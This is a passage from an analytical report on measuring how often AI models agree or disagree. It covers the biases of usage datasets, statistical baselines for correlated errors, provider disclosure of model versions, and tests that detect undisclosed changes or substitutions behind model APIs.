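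The researchers also tested how a company's method can shape its findings. Anthropic designed its Economic Index to study work. Deep Ganguli, who then led the company's societal impacts team, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company took about a million conversations and kept only those about work. The Observatory applied Anthropic's method to its own collection, which removed 48 per cent of the conversations.

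The removed conversations differed from the rest. Health and relationships came up in 44.2 per cent of them, compared with 31.2 per cent in Anthropic's analysis. The figures were 27.5 and 5.66 per cent for harassment and hate, and 16.7 and 2.4 per cent for sexual content. If a filter drops 48 per cent of conversations, and sexual content appears in 16.7 per cent of those and 2.4 per cent of the rest, the rate before filtering was about 9 per cent, about four times the rate in the filtered results.

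Anthropic replied that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters. OpenAI didn't respond. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a study of work, which doesn't need conversations about divorce. By 2026, the company had also broadened its reports to include personal use as a category. The 48 per cent figure describes the Observatory's collection, most of which didn't come from Anthropic's users, so it isn't an estimate of how much of Claude's real traffic the filter removed. But readers often treat company reports as general descriptions of AI use, and the reports still omit some subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports don't mention erotic content.

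Donated conversations can correct such omissions because a few examples are enough to prove that a kind of use exists. But they can't show market shares, because each model's share of a collection depends on how the researchers collected it. WildChat, which many studies use, offered people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, so it contains no conversations with other companies' models. Its users were also probably more technical than average, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models.

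Collections of shared links have a similar problem. Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation, and researchers gather these links online. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 conversations, of which 72 per cent are with ChatGPT. *sharetrawl* (2026), which extends it, has 244,484, of which 47 per cent are with ChatGPT and about a third with Grok. There is no evidence that Grok accounts for a third of chatbot use worldwide. *sharetrawl* found links in different places, and such collections overrepresent models whose users often post their conversations.

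Suppose model A has 90 million conversations a month and its users share one in 10,000, while model B has 10 million and its users share one in 1,000. A collection of every shared link would hold 9,000 conversations with A and 10,000 with B. B would appear to be used more, and collecting more months of links wouldn't correct the error. To correct it, researchers would need to know how often each model's users share conversations, but they can't calculate that without the total number of conversations for each model, which they don't have.

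The way researchers collect conversations also affects what those conversations look like. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found an average of 6.9 exchanges per conversation in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat. The Observatory's comparison of models may therefore partly reflect its sources. One of its seven collections consists of Grok conversations that users shared publicly, and people may be more willing to share an argument about politics than a request for help with homework. Donors may also hold back sensitive conversations, so the true rates of some uses could be higher still.

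Larger panels of volunteers reduce some of these problems. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by 73,852 people in the United States, and finds that one conversation in ten is mainly about health. Its data make it possible to follow the same people over time and compare age groups, but they cover only one company's product. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) uses 48,495 conversations from only 82 American adults, an average of almost 600 each, so a few heavy users could skew the totals.

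A panel could measure consumer shares if researchers chose the members at random and recorded their use of every chatbot. With 10,000 members, it could estimate the proportion of people who use a given service to within about one percentage point. Estimates of each service's share of messages would be less precise, because some people send hundreds of times as many messages as others. The main difficulty would be persuading randomly chosen people to give strangers access to their conversations, although researchers could count messages without reading them. The panel would also miss models called by companies' own software, including software used to decide whom to interview or lend to.

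## Whether disagreement can be measured from the models' answers

Outsiders can find out how often two models disagree even if they can't find out how many people use them. They need an account with each provider, a set of questions and a rule for deciding when two answers differ. Counting the disagreements is easy and accurate. Choosing the right questions is harder, and so is deciding how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

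### From questions to a disagreement rate

To measure how often two models disagree about job applications, a researcher should use a random sample of the applications employers receive, because a margin of error describes only the population the sample came from. Most studies use exam questions instead, so their results, however precise, apply only to exam questions.

The researcher then keeps everything else that could change an answer the same, including the wording, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even one added word can change the results. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to choose between defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Ending the question with "right?" raised one model's rate of agreement with the user by 32 percentage points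 and lowered another's by the same amount.

Whether the models reason before answering may matter less, at least on average. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five leading models 100 moral scenarios and scored their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.781 without reasoning and 0.789 with it, but these averages combine easy and hard scenarios, which differed sharply.

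Poorly chosen test settings can create patterns that look like shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's mistakes on different questions seemed related when every question used the same random seed or the same worked examples, but not with independently drawn answers. Some models also favour certain answer letters, so two models that both pick "A" when unsure will share errors unrelated to the subject. Rotating the answer options reveals this bias.

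One answer from each model to each question is enough to estimate a disagreement rate. Asking each model twice also shows how often it contradicts itself. A rule based on Q, the chance that two random users get different answers, has to take this into account. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected five answers to each question from each of 38 models. For each pair of models, they compared every answer from one with every answer from the other, giving up to 25 comparisons per question.

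The next step is to judge whether the answers differ. A program can compare short answers such as "interview" and "reject", but even simple programs make mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that an early grading program looked for the first letter in each reply and misjudged wordy models, which made its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick wrong by 26 percentage points. For longer answers, researchers usually ask another language model to judge and have people check a sample of its decisions. Parikh did this in a study of how models respond to pressure from users. The judges' agreement with a human coder, on a similar scale from chance to perfect, was 0.80 to 0.87 for most of the reported categories but 0.54 for one.

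Collecting more answers doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. If two models disagree on 8 per cent of questions, and the judge mislabels 5 per cent of agreements and 5 per cent of disagreements, the measured rate will be 12.2 per cent. A researcher who has estimated the judge's error rate from a human-checked sample can use it to correct the measured rate to 8 per cent.

A regulator applying a limit on Q can stop here, because Q uses the plain disagreement rate. A researcher who wants to know whether two models agree *more than they should* has to allow for accuracy, since two good models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure for multiple-choice questions:

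κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models agree on 90 per cent of four-option questions. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, expected agreement is 81.3 per cent and κ is 0.46. If each is right half the time, expected agreement is 33.3 per cent and κ is 0.85. In the second case, the models must pick the same wrong option on at least 40 per cent of the questions, while independent models would do so on about 8 per cent.

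### What a test costs

For a true disagreement rate d, the number of questions needed to estimate it to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) ÷ 0.02²

The number of questions needed is largest when d is one half, where it is 2,401, so about 2,400 randomly chosen questions are always enough for one pair of models. Ten models would have to give about 24,000 answers in total. These would be enough to calculate disagreement rates for all 45 pairs, because each model's answers can be compared with those of the other nine.

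Fewer questions are needed if the models disagree less often, and a disagreement rate of 8 per cent requires only about 700. In the invented town, the models disagreed on 40 of 500 applications. The margin of error is 2.4 points, so the true rate is probably between 5.6 and 10.4 per cent, and the models meet the council's minimum of 5 per cent.

With 45 pairs, about two of the 95 per cent intervals will miss the true rate. A researcher would need about 6,600 questions to be 95 per cent confident that none of them misses. That level of confidence would matter if a company could be fined over any single pair.

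Testing dozens of models is cheap enough for a university department or a newspaper. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and spent about $270 on the reported experiments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports spending about $1,000 on 25 models. Parikh's tests, which mostly require very short replies, cost a median of three cents per model. Tests that involve long reasoning or long documents would cost more.

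Researchers should expect to lose some answers to errors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which four models received 3,000 questions through Microsoft's Azure cloud. After the researchers dropped every question on which any model returned an error, 1,350 remained. That is a fair number, but if safety filters or length limits caused the errors, the remaining questions are not a random sample of the original 3,000.

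A margin of two points is good enough for most purposes. In the earlier example of a market with three models, an error of two points in every disagreement rate would change Q by about 0.01, compared with 0.026 from changing the models' market shares.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

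When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a Writer model, palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A result like this would justify asking the companies for an explanation, although it can't prove that one model derives from the other.

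Sharing a developer raised the matching rate by about two points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Using κ, Goel and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers.

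Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. This is a reason not to let one of the models in a disagreement test decide whether the answers differ.

Shared mistakes limit what a user gains by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Correlated errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because a vote that counts weak models equally can be less accurate than a strong model even without them.

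Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often all of them fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems that all of them attempted, and every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate. A study of how often every system fails the same person should therefore give all the models the same questions and count the ones they all fail.

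Such failures become harder to count as models improve. If two models are each wrong on 3 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, a test of 2,400 questions will contain about two that both get wrong. Researchers then need far more questions or much harder ones, and hard questions with reliable answers are scarce.

Kim and colleagues also looked at hiring, the usual example in arguments about monoculture. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate firms that each interviewed the top quarter of their applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. The comparison exaggerates the harm because all the firms were filling the same job. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to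 it, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

### Answers with no right option

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on open-ended requests, which are closer to what most people ask chatbots than multiple-choice questions are. They took 100 requests from WildChat, a collection of donated conversations, and had each model answer every one 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the similarity of the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, and the study described the other answers as a smaller cluster around time as a weaver.

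*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines what these similarity scores would be if the models weren't alike. The original study compared its scores only with those for pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the original study's range. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study used as its main sign of convergence.

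Some convergence remained, since the original study's answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody knows whether people's answers would converge less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with human writers and abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

They got a clearer result by labelling what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent chose a river. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65 per cent of the time, which is easier to interpret than a similarity of 0.8. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. When prompts asked for something unexpected, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. A company could therefore change how much its product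 agrees with a rival's by editing the system prompt.

Parikh's simplest test doesn't use embeddings. When asked to pick any word, 27 of 44 models said "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 94 per cent of the time. These questions have no wrong answers, so difficulty can't explain the agreement. But again there is no human comparison, and many people would also say "oak".

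Researchers can compare factual answers claim by claim. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.7 million responses on 155 topics from 27 models, split them into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied each other. They calculated the effective number of different claims each model made, using the same formula that Hodel and West apply to models. In most model families, the claims had become more varied over three years, which is some evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. Every model's claims were still less varied than those in the first 40 pages of a Google search.

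The same steps would work for comparing two models' answers, but the grouping makes mistakes. In checks by an automated judge, it missed about 14 per cent of the claims that belonged in a group. A test that used this grouping would therefore count some paraphrases as disagreements.

### When agreement becomes dangerous

A disagreement rate measured under normal conditions may not show what happens when every model receives the same false information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated financial market.

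The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged five responses to each. Sensible traders will all buy a share that is obviously cheap, so they removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated the rest between models. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while pairs from the same provider weren't clearly more correlated than others. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because they come from only seven models and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

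In the market, prices followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model a stream of commentary falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

All the language models in each run were copies of one model, and the commentary told them to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment shows how much damage a shared falsehood can do, but not whether a mixture of models would have been less affected. A regulator could test this by including misleading documents in a disagreement test and checking how many models are misled by the same ones.

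### How the baseline changes the result

The main objection to all claims of excessive agreement comes from Jo and colleagues, including Nikhil Garg, who also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that psychologists use for exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They count only the agreement that this model doesn't explain as excess.

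| Models analysed | What the baseline allows for | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 models on HELM | Ability only | Mostly positive, strongly so for some pairs |
| All 72 models on HELM | Ability and difficulty | Much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs |
| OpenAI's models only | Ability and difficulty | Little beyond noise |
| OpenAI's models, analysed together with all the others | Ability and difficulty | Positive again |

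The last two rows describe the same OpenAI models answering the same questions. As in the earlier test with one type of classifier, the analysis attributed shared failures to hard questions until it included other models that answered some of those questions correctly.

Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the models on HELM form a monoculture. They are more confident about the 451 models they analysed on Hugging Face, which fell into two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow who had built or contributed the models, and matched neither overall accuracy nor subject.

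Kim and colleagues' figure of 60 per cent is open to a similar objection. Their baseline of 33 per cent assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that on each question, models choose the same tempting option in three quarters of their mistakes and split the rest evenly between the other two. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would then choose the same option 59 per cent of the time. Tieman and Markou deal with this by estimating how tempting each option is from the other 36 models in their test and counting only a pair's agreement beyond what those estimates predict.

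Forecasting is a more extreme case. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which can make their errors correlate even if their forecasts don't. If half the events happen, two forecasters whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to each other or to the events will have errors with a correlation of 0.86. So 0.77 alone is not evidence that the models think alike. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions.

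There is also evidence against blaming everything on difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, compared with 5.79 for human annotators. A majority vote of the models was 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote of independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of that shortfall.

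Kohli reaches a different conclusion from Jo and colleagues partly because the two papers define difficulty differently. Kohli counts a question as hard if people disagree about it, whereas Jo and colleagues count it as hard if models get it wrong. A question that is easy for people but that every model fails is therefore a shared blind spot in Kohli's analysis and a hard question in Jo and colleagues'. Kohli's description seems more useful to someone relying on these models. But Kohli also treats the majority of the human annotators as correct, so any interpretation shared by the models but not by the annotators counts as an error.

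Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the models, questions and baselines on principled grounds before looking at the results, repeating the analysis with every reasonable baseline, and investigating any differences between the results. A regulator can often avoid the problem by using quantities that need no baseline, such as the plain disagreement rate or the rate at which both models are wrong.

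### What deeper access would add

Log-probabilities can show that two models nearly agree even when their answers differ. Suppose model A gives "interview" a probability of 51 per cent and model B gives it 49. If each returns only its more likely answer, they appear to disagree, although their probabilities are almost identical. Goel and colleagues therefore designed their measure to use probabilities. When a provider withholds them, the measure can treat the chosen answer as certain.

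With text alone, a researcher needs about 96 answers to estimate the probability for one application to within ten percentage points. Collecting that many is worthwhile for a disputed case but unnecessary for an average. If each model samples its answers according to its probabilities, as it does for users, one answer per question from each model gives an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate. Log-probabilities are also less informative for models that reason first, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model writes "interview". Researchers can therefore still measure disagreement among the newest closed models, which no longer provide log-probabilities, though less conveniently.

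Access to a model's parameters lets researchers look for the causes of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3 per cent of the time in their written answers, and both models' probes did so 9.1 per cent of the time. The probes were more accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers. This suggests that the shared mistakes don't arise only when a model puts its answer into words, although it doesn't show where they come from. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on a closed model without the company's help.

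Text can provide some of the same information. Tieman and Markou measured how well two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compress together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose answers had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for meaning and accuracy, but the measurement required only ordinary API access.

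Only usage data can show what people ask the models. Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from real users, but they kept only short, non-toxic English requests that opened a conversation with GPT-4, and then selected 100 of the open-ended ones. Outsiders also cannot see the customer files and long conversations that shape many answers.

The correct answers to real questions are rarely known in advance, so usage data alone wouldn't show how often models are wrong together. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that works with text. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which claim is true. In their tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted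 were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Which figures are available now

An outsider can now measure, to within two percentage points, how often any two closed models with public APIs disagree on a published set of questions, on given dates and with given settings. The same test can measure how often each model contradicts itself. Where the questions have agreed answers, it can also measure how often both models are wrong, provided such errors are common enough to count. Anyone claiming that the models agree too much needs a baseline for comparison, and should report a range of results that covers several baselines.

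Researchers can't calculate the disagreement rate across everything people ask without usage data, which providers have not released. They can measure the rate for each kind of question, which would take about 480,000 answers for 20 kinds of question and ten models. Once providers release usage data, anyone could calculate the overall rate as an average weighted by how often people ask each kind of question.

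The weights given to different kinds of question sometimes won't matter, because the overall rate of disagreement must lie between the lowest and highest rates for the separate kinds. If two models disagree on at least 6 per cent of legal questions, medical questions and every other kind that a rule covers, they meet a minimum of 5 per cent however people divide their use, as long as the test questions of each kind resemble the real ones.

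## Whether the model tested is the model people use

A disagreement rate and a market share can be combined only if they describe the same system. Researchers usually test one named version of a model through its API, while usage figures usually cover everyone who uses a product or a family of models. If some of those users get a different model from the one tested, the combined estimate can be wrong even though both measurements are accurate.

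In the earlier market where A, B and C have 60, 25 and 15 per cent of use, Q is about 0.172, and an invented law requires at least 0.185. Suppose half of A's users get a cheaper version, A′, which disagrees with A on 10 per cent of questions and with B and C as often as A does. In 18 per cent of random pairs of users, one gets A and the other gets A′, which adds 0.018 to Q. The true Q is therefore about 0.190, and the market complies with the law, although the researchers concluded that it didn't.

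The possible error has a limit. Suppose the tested versions of A and B disagree at rate d. Let a be the rate at which A's product gives a different answer from the tested version of A, and let b be the same for B. The products' answers can differ only if the tested versions differ or at least one product departs from its tested version. The same reasoning in reverse gives a lower limit, so the products' disagreement rate lies between

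d − a − b and d + a + b

If d is 8 per cent and a and b are each 2 per cent, the products disagree on between 4 and 12 per cent of questions. The town council that required 5 per cent couldn't tell whether its two leading models complied.

### How one name can cover several systems

The name in an API request may refer to different models at different times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these changes, so a researcher could use the date of a test to identify which release was tested. Google and Anthropic also offer names that they later point to newer versions. Only two of the nine providers in the study publish a central list showing which snapshot, or fixed version, each such name currently refers to.

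Products such as ChatGPT route people to different models, so a researcher who requests a fixed snapshot still doesn't know which system ordinary users get. The same version of GPT-5 may also answer a question on one service and refuse it on another, because Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't.

The gap between chatbots and APIs is probably the most serious for anyone combining shares with disagreement rates, because the largest user counts are for chatbots and most disagreement tests use APIs. Seven of the nine providers run both, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Outsiders could estimate the gap by putting the same few hundred questions to a provider's chatbot and its API, and allowing for how often the API's answers to the same question differ.

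Hosts can also change a model. Many save money through quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits and can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI discloses the quantization it uses for each model. It runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't state the precision it uses for the same model.

Providers and hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was 338 days. Businesses surveyed in the summer of 2026 could still have been using Claude 3 Haiku when a researcher with only an Anthropic account could no longer test it.

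Retirement also prevents researchers from repeating old tests. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent used one that the provider had since shut down. Only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version produced a result, even when that version is still available.

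### A scorecard for undisclosed changes

Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't disclose it. They scored how well nine companies document changes to the models they serve: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions and a maximum score of 37 points. They asked four further questions about seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

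One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source and a quoted passage. The other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. That rate is known for the Transparency Index. The paper also contradicts itself on how many providers document changes in how existing versions behave, giving the number as four in one place and three in another.

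Companies scored an average of 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. Two companies had no comparable chatbot and could earn only 35 points. Allowing for this raises the average to 45.0 per cent. OpenAI earned the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

The average gives a machine-readable changelog the same weight as naming the exact model used in a safety evaluation, so the individual answers are more informative.

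| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names in its API | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
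| Lets outsiders trace an API answer to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |

In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which snapshot produced them, although the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic says it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

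The zero for tracing answers reflects a demanding standard. A provider could publish a perfect list of snapshots and evaluations and still fail, because customers would have to trust that the named snapshot produced the answer. Passing would probably require technical proof such as attestation. Replicate comes closest among the hosts because it labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run what the label describes.

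A disagreement test doesn't need this whole chain. A researcher comparing two models' hiring recommendations can ignore their safety reports, but needs to know that the tested versions are the ones employers use. A dated name and an honest provider are enough for that only if employers call the same API version and their software doesn't add its own instructions or use a different host.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose any change to a component such as a system prompt, filter or routing policy. Larger shifts in a model's answers would require updated documentation, and shifts in its capabilities would require a new evaluation. The first requirement would help most here, because researchers would know when to repeat a test without anyone having to agree on how large a change must be to count.

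Six of the nine companies have terms of service that may also discourage independent testing, though only Cohere's explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses of their services, and Abraham and Bucknall think this could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Applying it to a university study of how often models disagree seems a stretch, and researchers regularly publish such comparisons. Their example of enforcement, from press reports, is that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat academics. Even so, a researcher whose project depends on an account may not want to risk losing it, which is why the paper recommends legal protection for good-faith benchmarking.

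### Detecting a change from the answers

When providers don't announce changes, outsiders can look for them statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. It counts how many characters match, position by position, in each pair of answers. The distance between the two sources is

D = (average match within source 1) + (average match within source 2) − 2 × (average match between the sources)

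If both sources run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger D could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sources many times and recalculates D each time. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each one host's version of a Llama model. Eleven differed from the parameters Meta had published. For a closed model, a tester can compare this month's answers with last month's instead.

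Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over time. Among 189 endpoints watched for more than four months, the test found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

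It found no changes on OpenAI's own API, across 19 endpoints observed for a combined 6.9 years. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year, so those endpoints were probably more stable than average. The team did detect a change in GPT-4o on Azure, which is another reason to record the host as well as the model. The test can't show what changed. When asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

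*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The team searches for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can make it favour one of them. If a model used to alternate between the two words and now always gives the same one, something has probably changed.

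The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. But the endpoints were mostly cheap, and the method failed on two others where the model's reasoning was hidden, as it is in leading closed models.

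Partial changes are harder to find. In 2025 an infrastructure fault at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified it. At its peak, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so *a* in the formula above could have been as high as 16 percentage points.

Suppose a substitute model handles a fraction ε of requests, and a fraction q of its answers are ones that the advertised model would never give. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in m requests is

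1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ

If ε is 10 per cent and q is one half, 60 requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching the substitute. If ε is 1 per cent, about 600 are needed. When the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number of requests needed can grow with the square of 1/ε, so halving the substituted fraction can quadruple it.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test that tells models apart by asking them for random numbers, which each model tends to pick in its own way. It distinguished the models in 218 of 272 pairs, and many of the remaining 54 pairs were of closely related models. This is a serious weakness, because a provider that quietly routes requests to a cheaper model will probably choose one of its own.

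*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. Honest hosts choose different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less likely. The test adjusts for this and counts the answers that still stand out. When the researchers required two older tests, including model equality testing, to tolerate the same variation, neither detected a 10 per cent substitution in 200 requests.

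The table compares the tests. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Detection in trials | Cost | Main obstacle with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Caught typical alterations 77.4% of the time | Under $1 per test | Weak on small or partial changes |
| Log-probability tracking | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Few new models return log-probabilities |
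| Near-tied first words | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Hidden reasoning |
| IRIS | Caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms | 80 requests | Needs a trusted source of the same model |
| *API-TAIL* | Caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 in API charges, plus computing time | Needs the parameters |

In one setting, even the last test always failed to detect when an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced 10 per cent of a newer one's answers, although it usually detected the same older model when another host supplied it.

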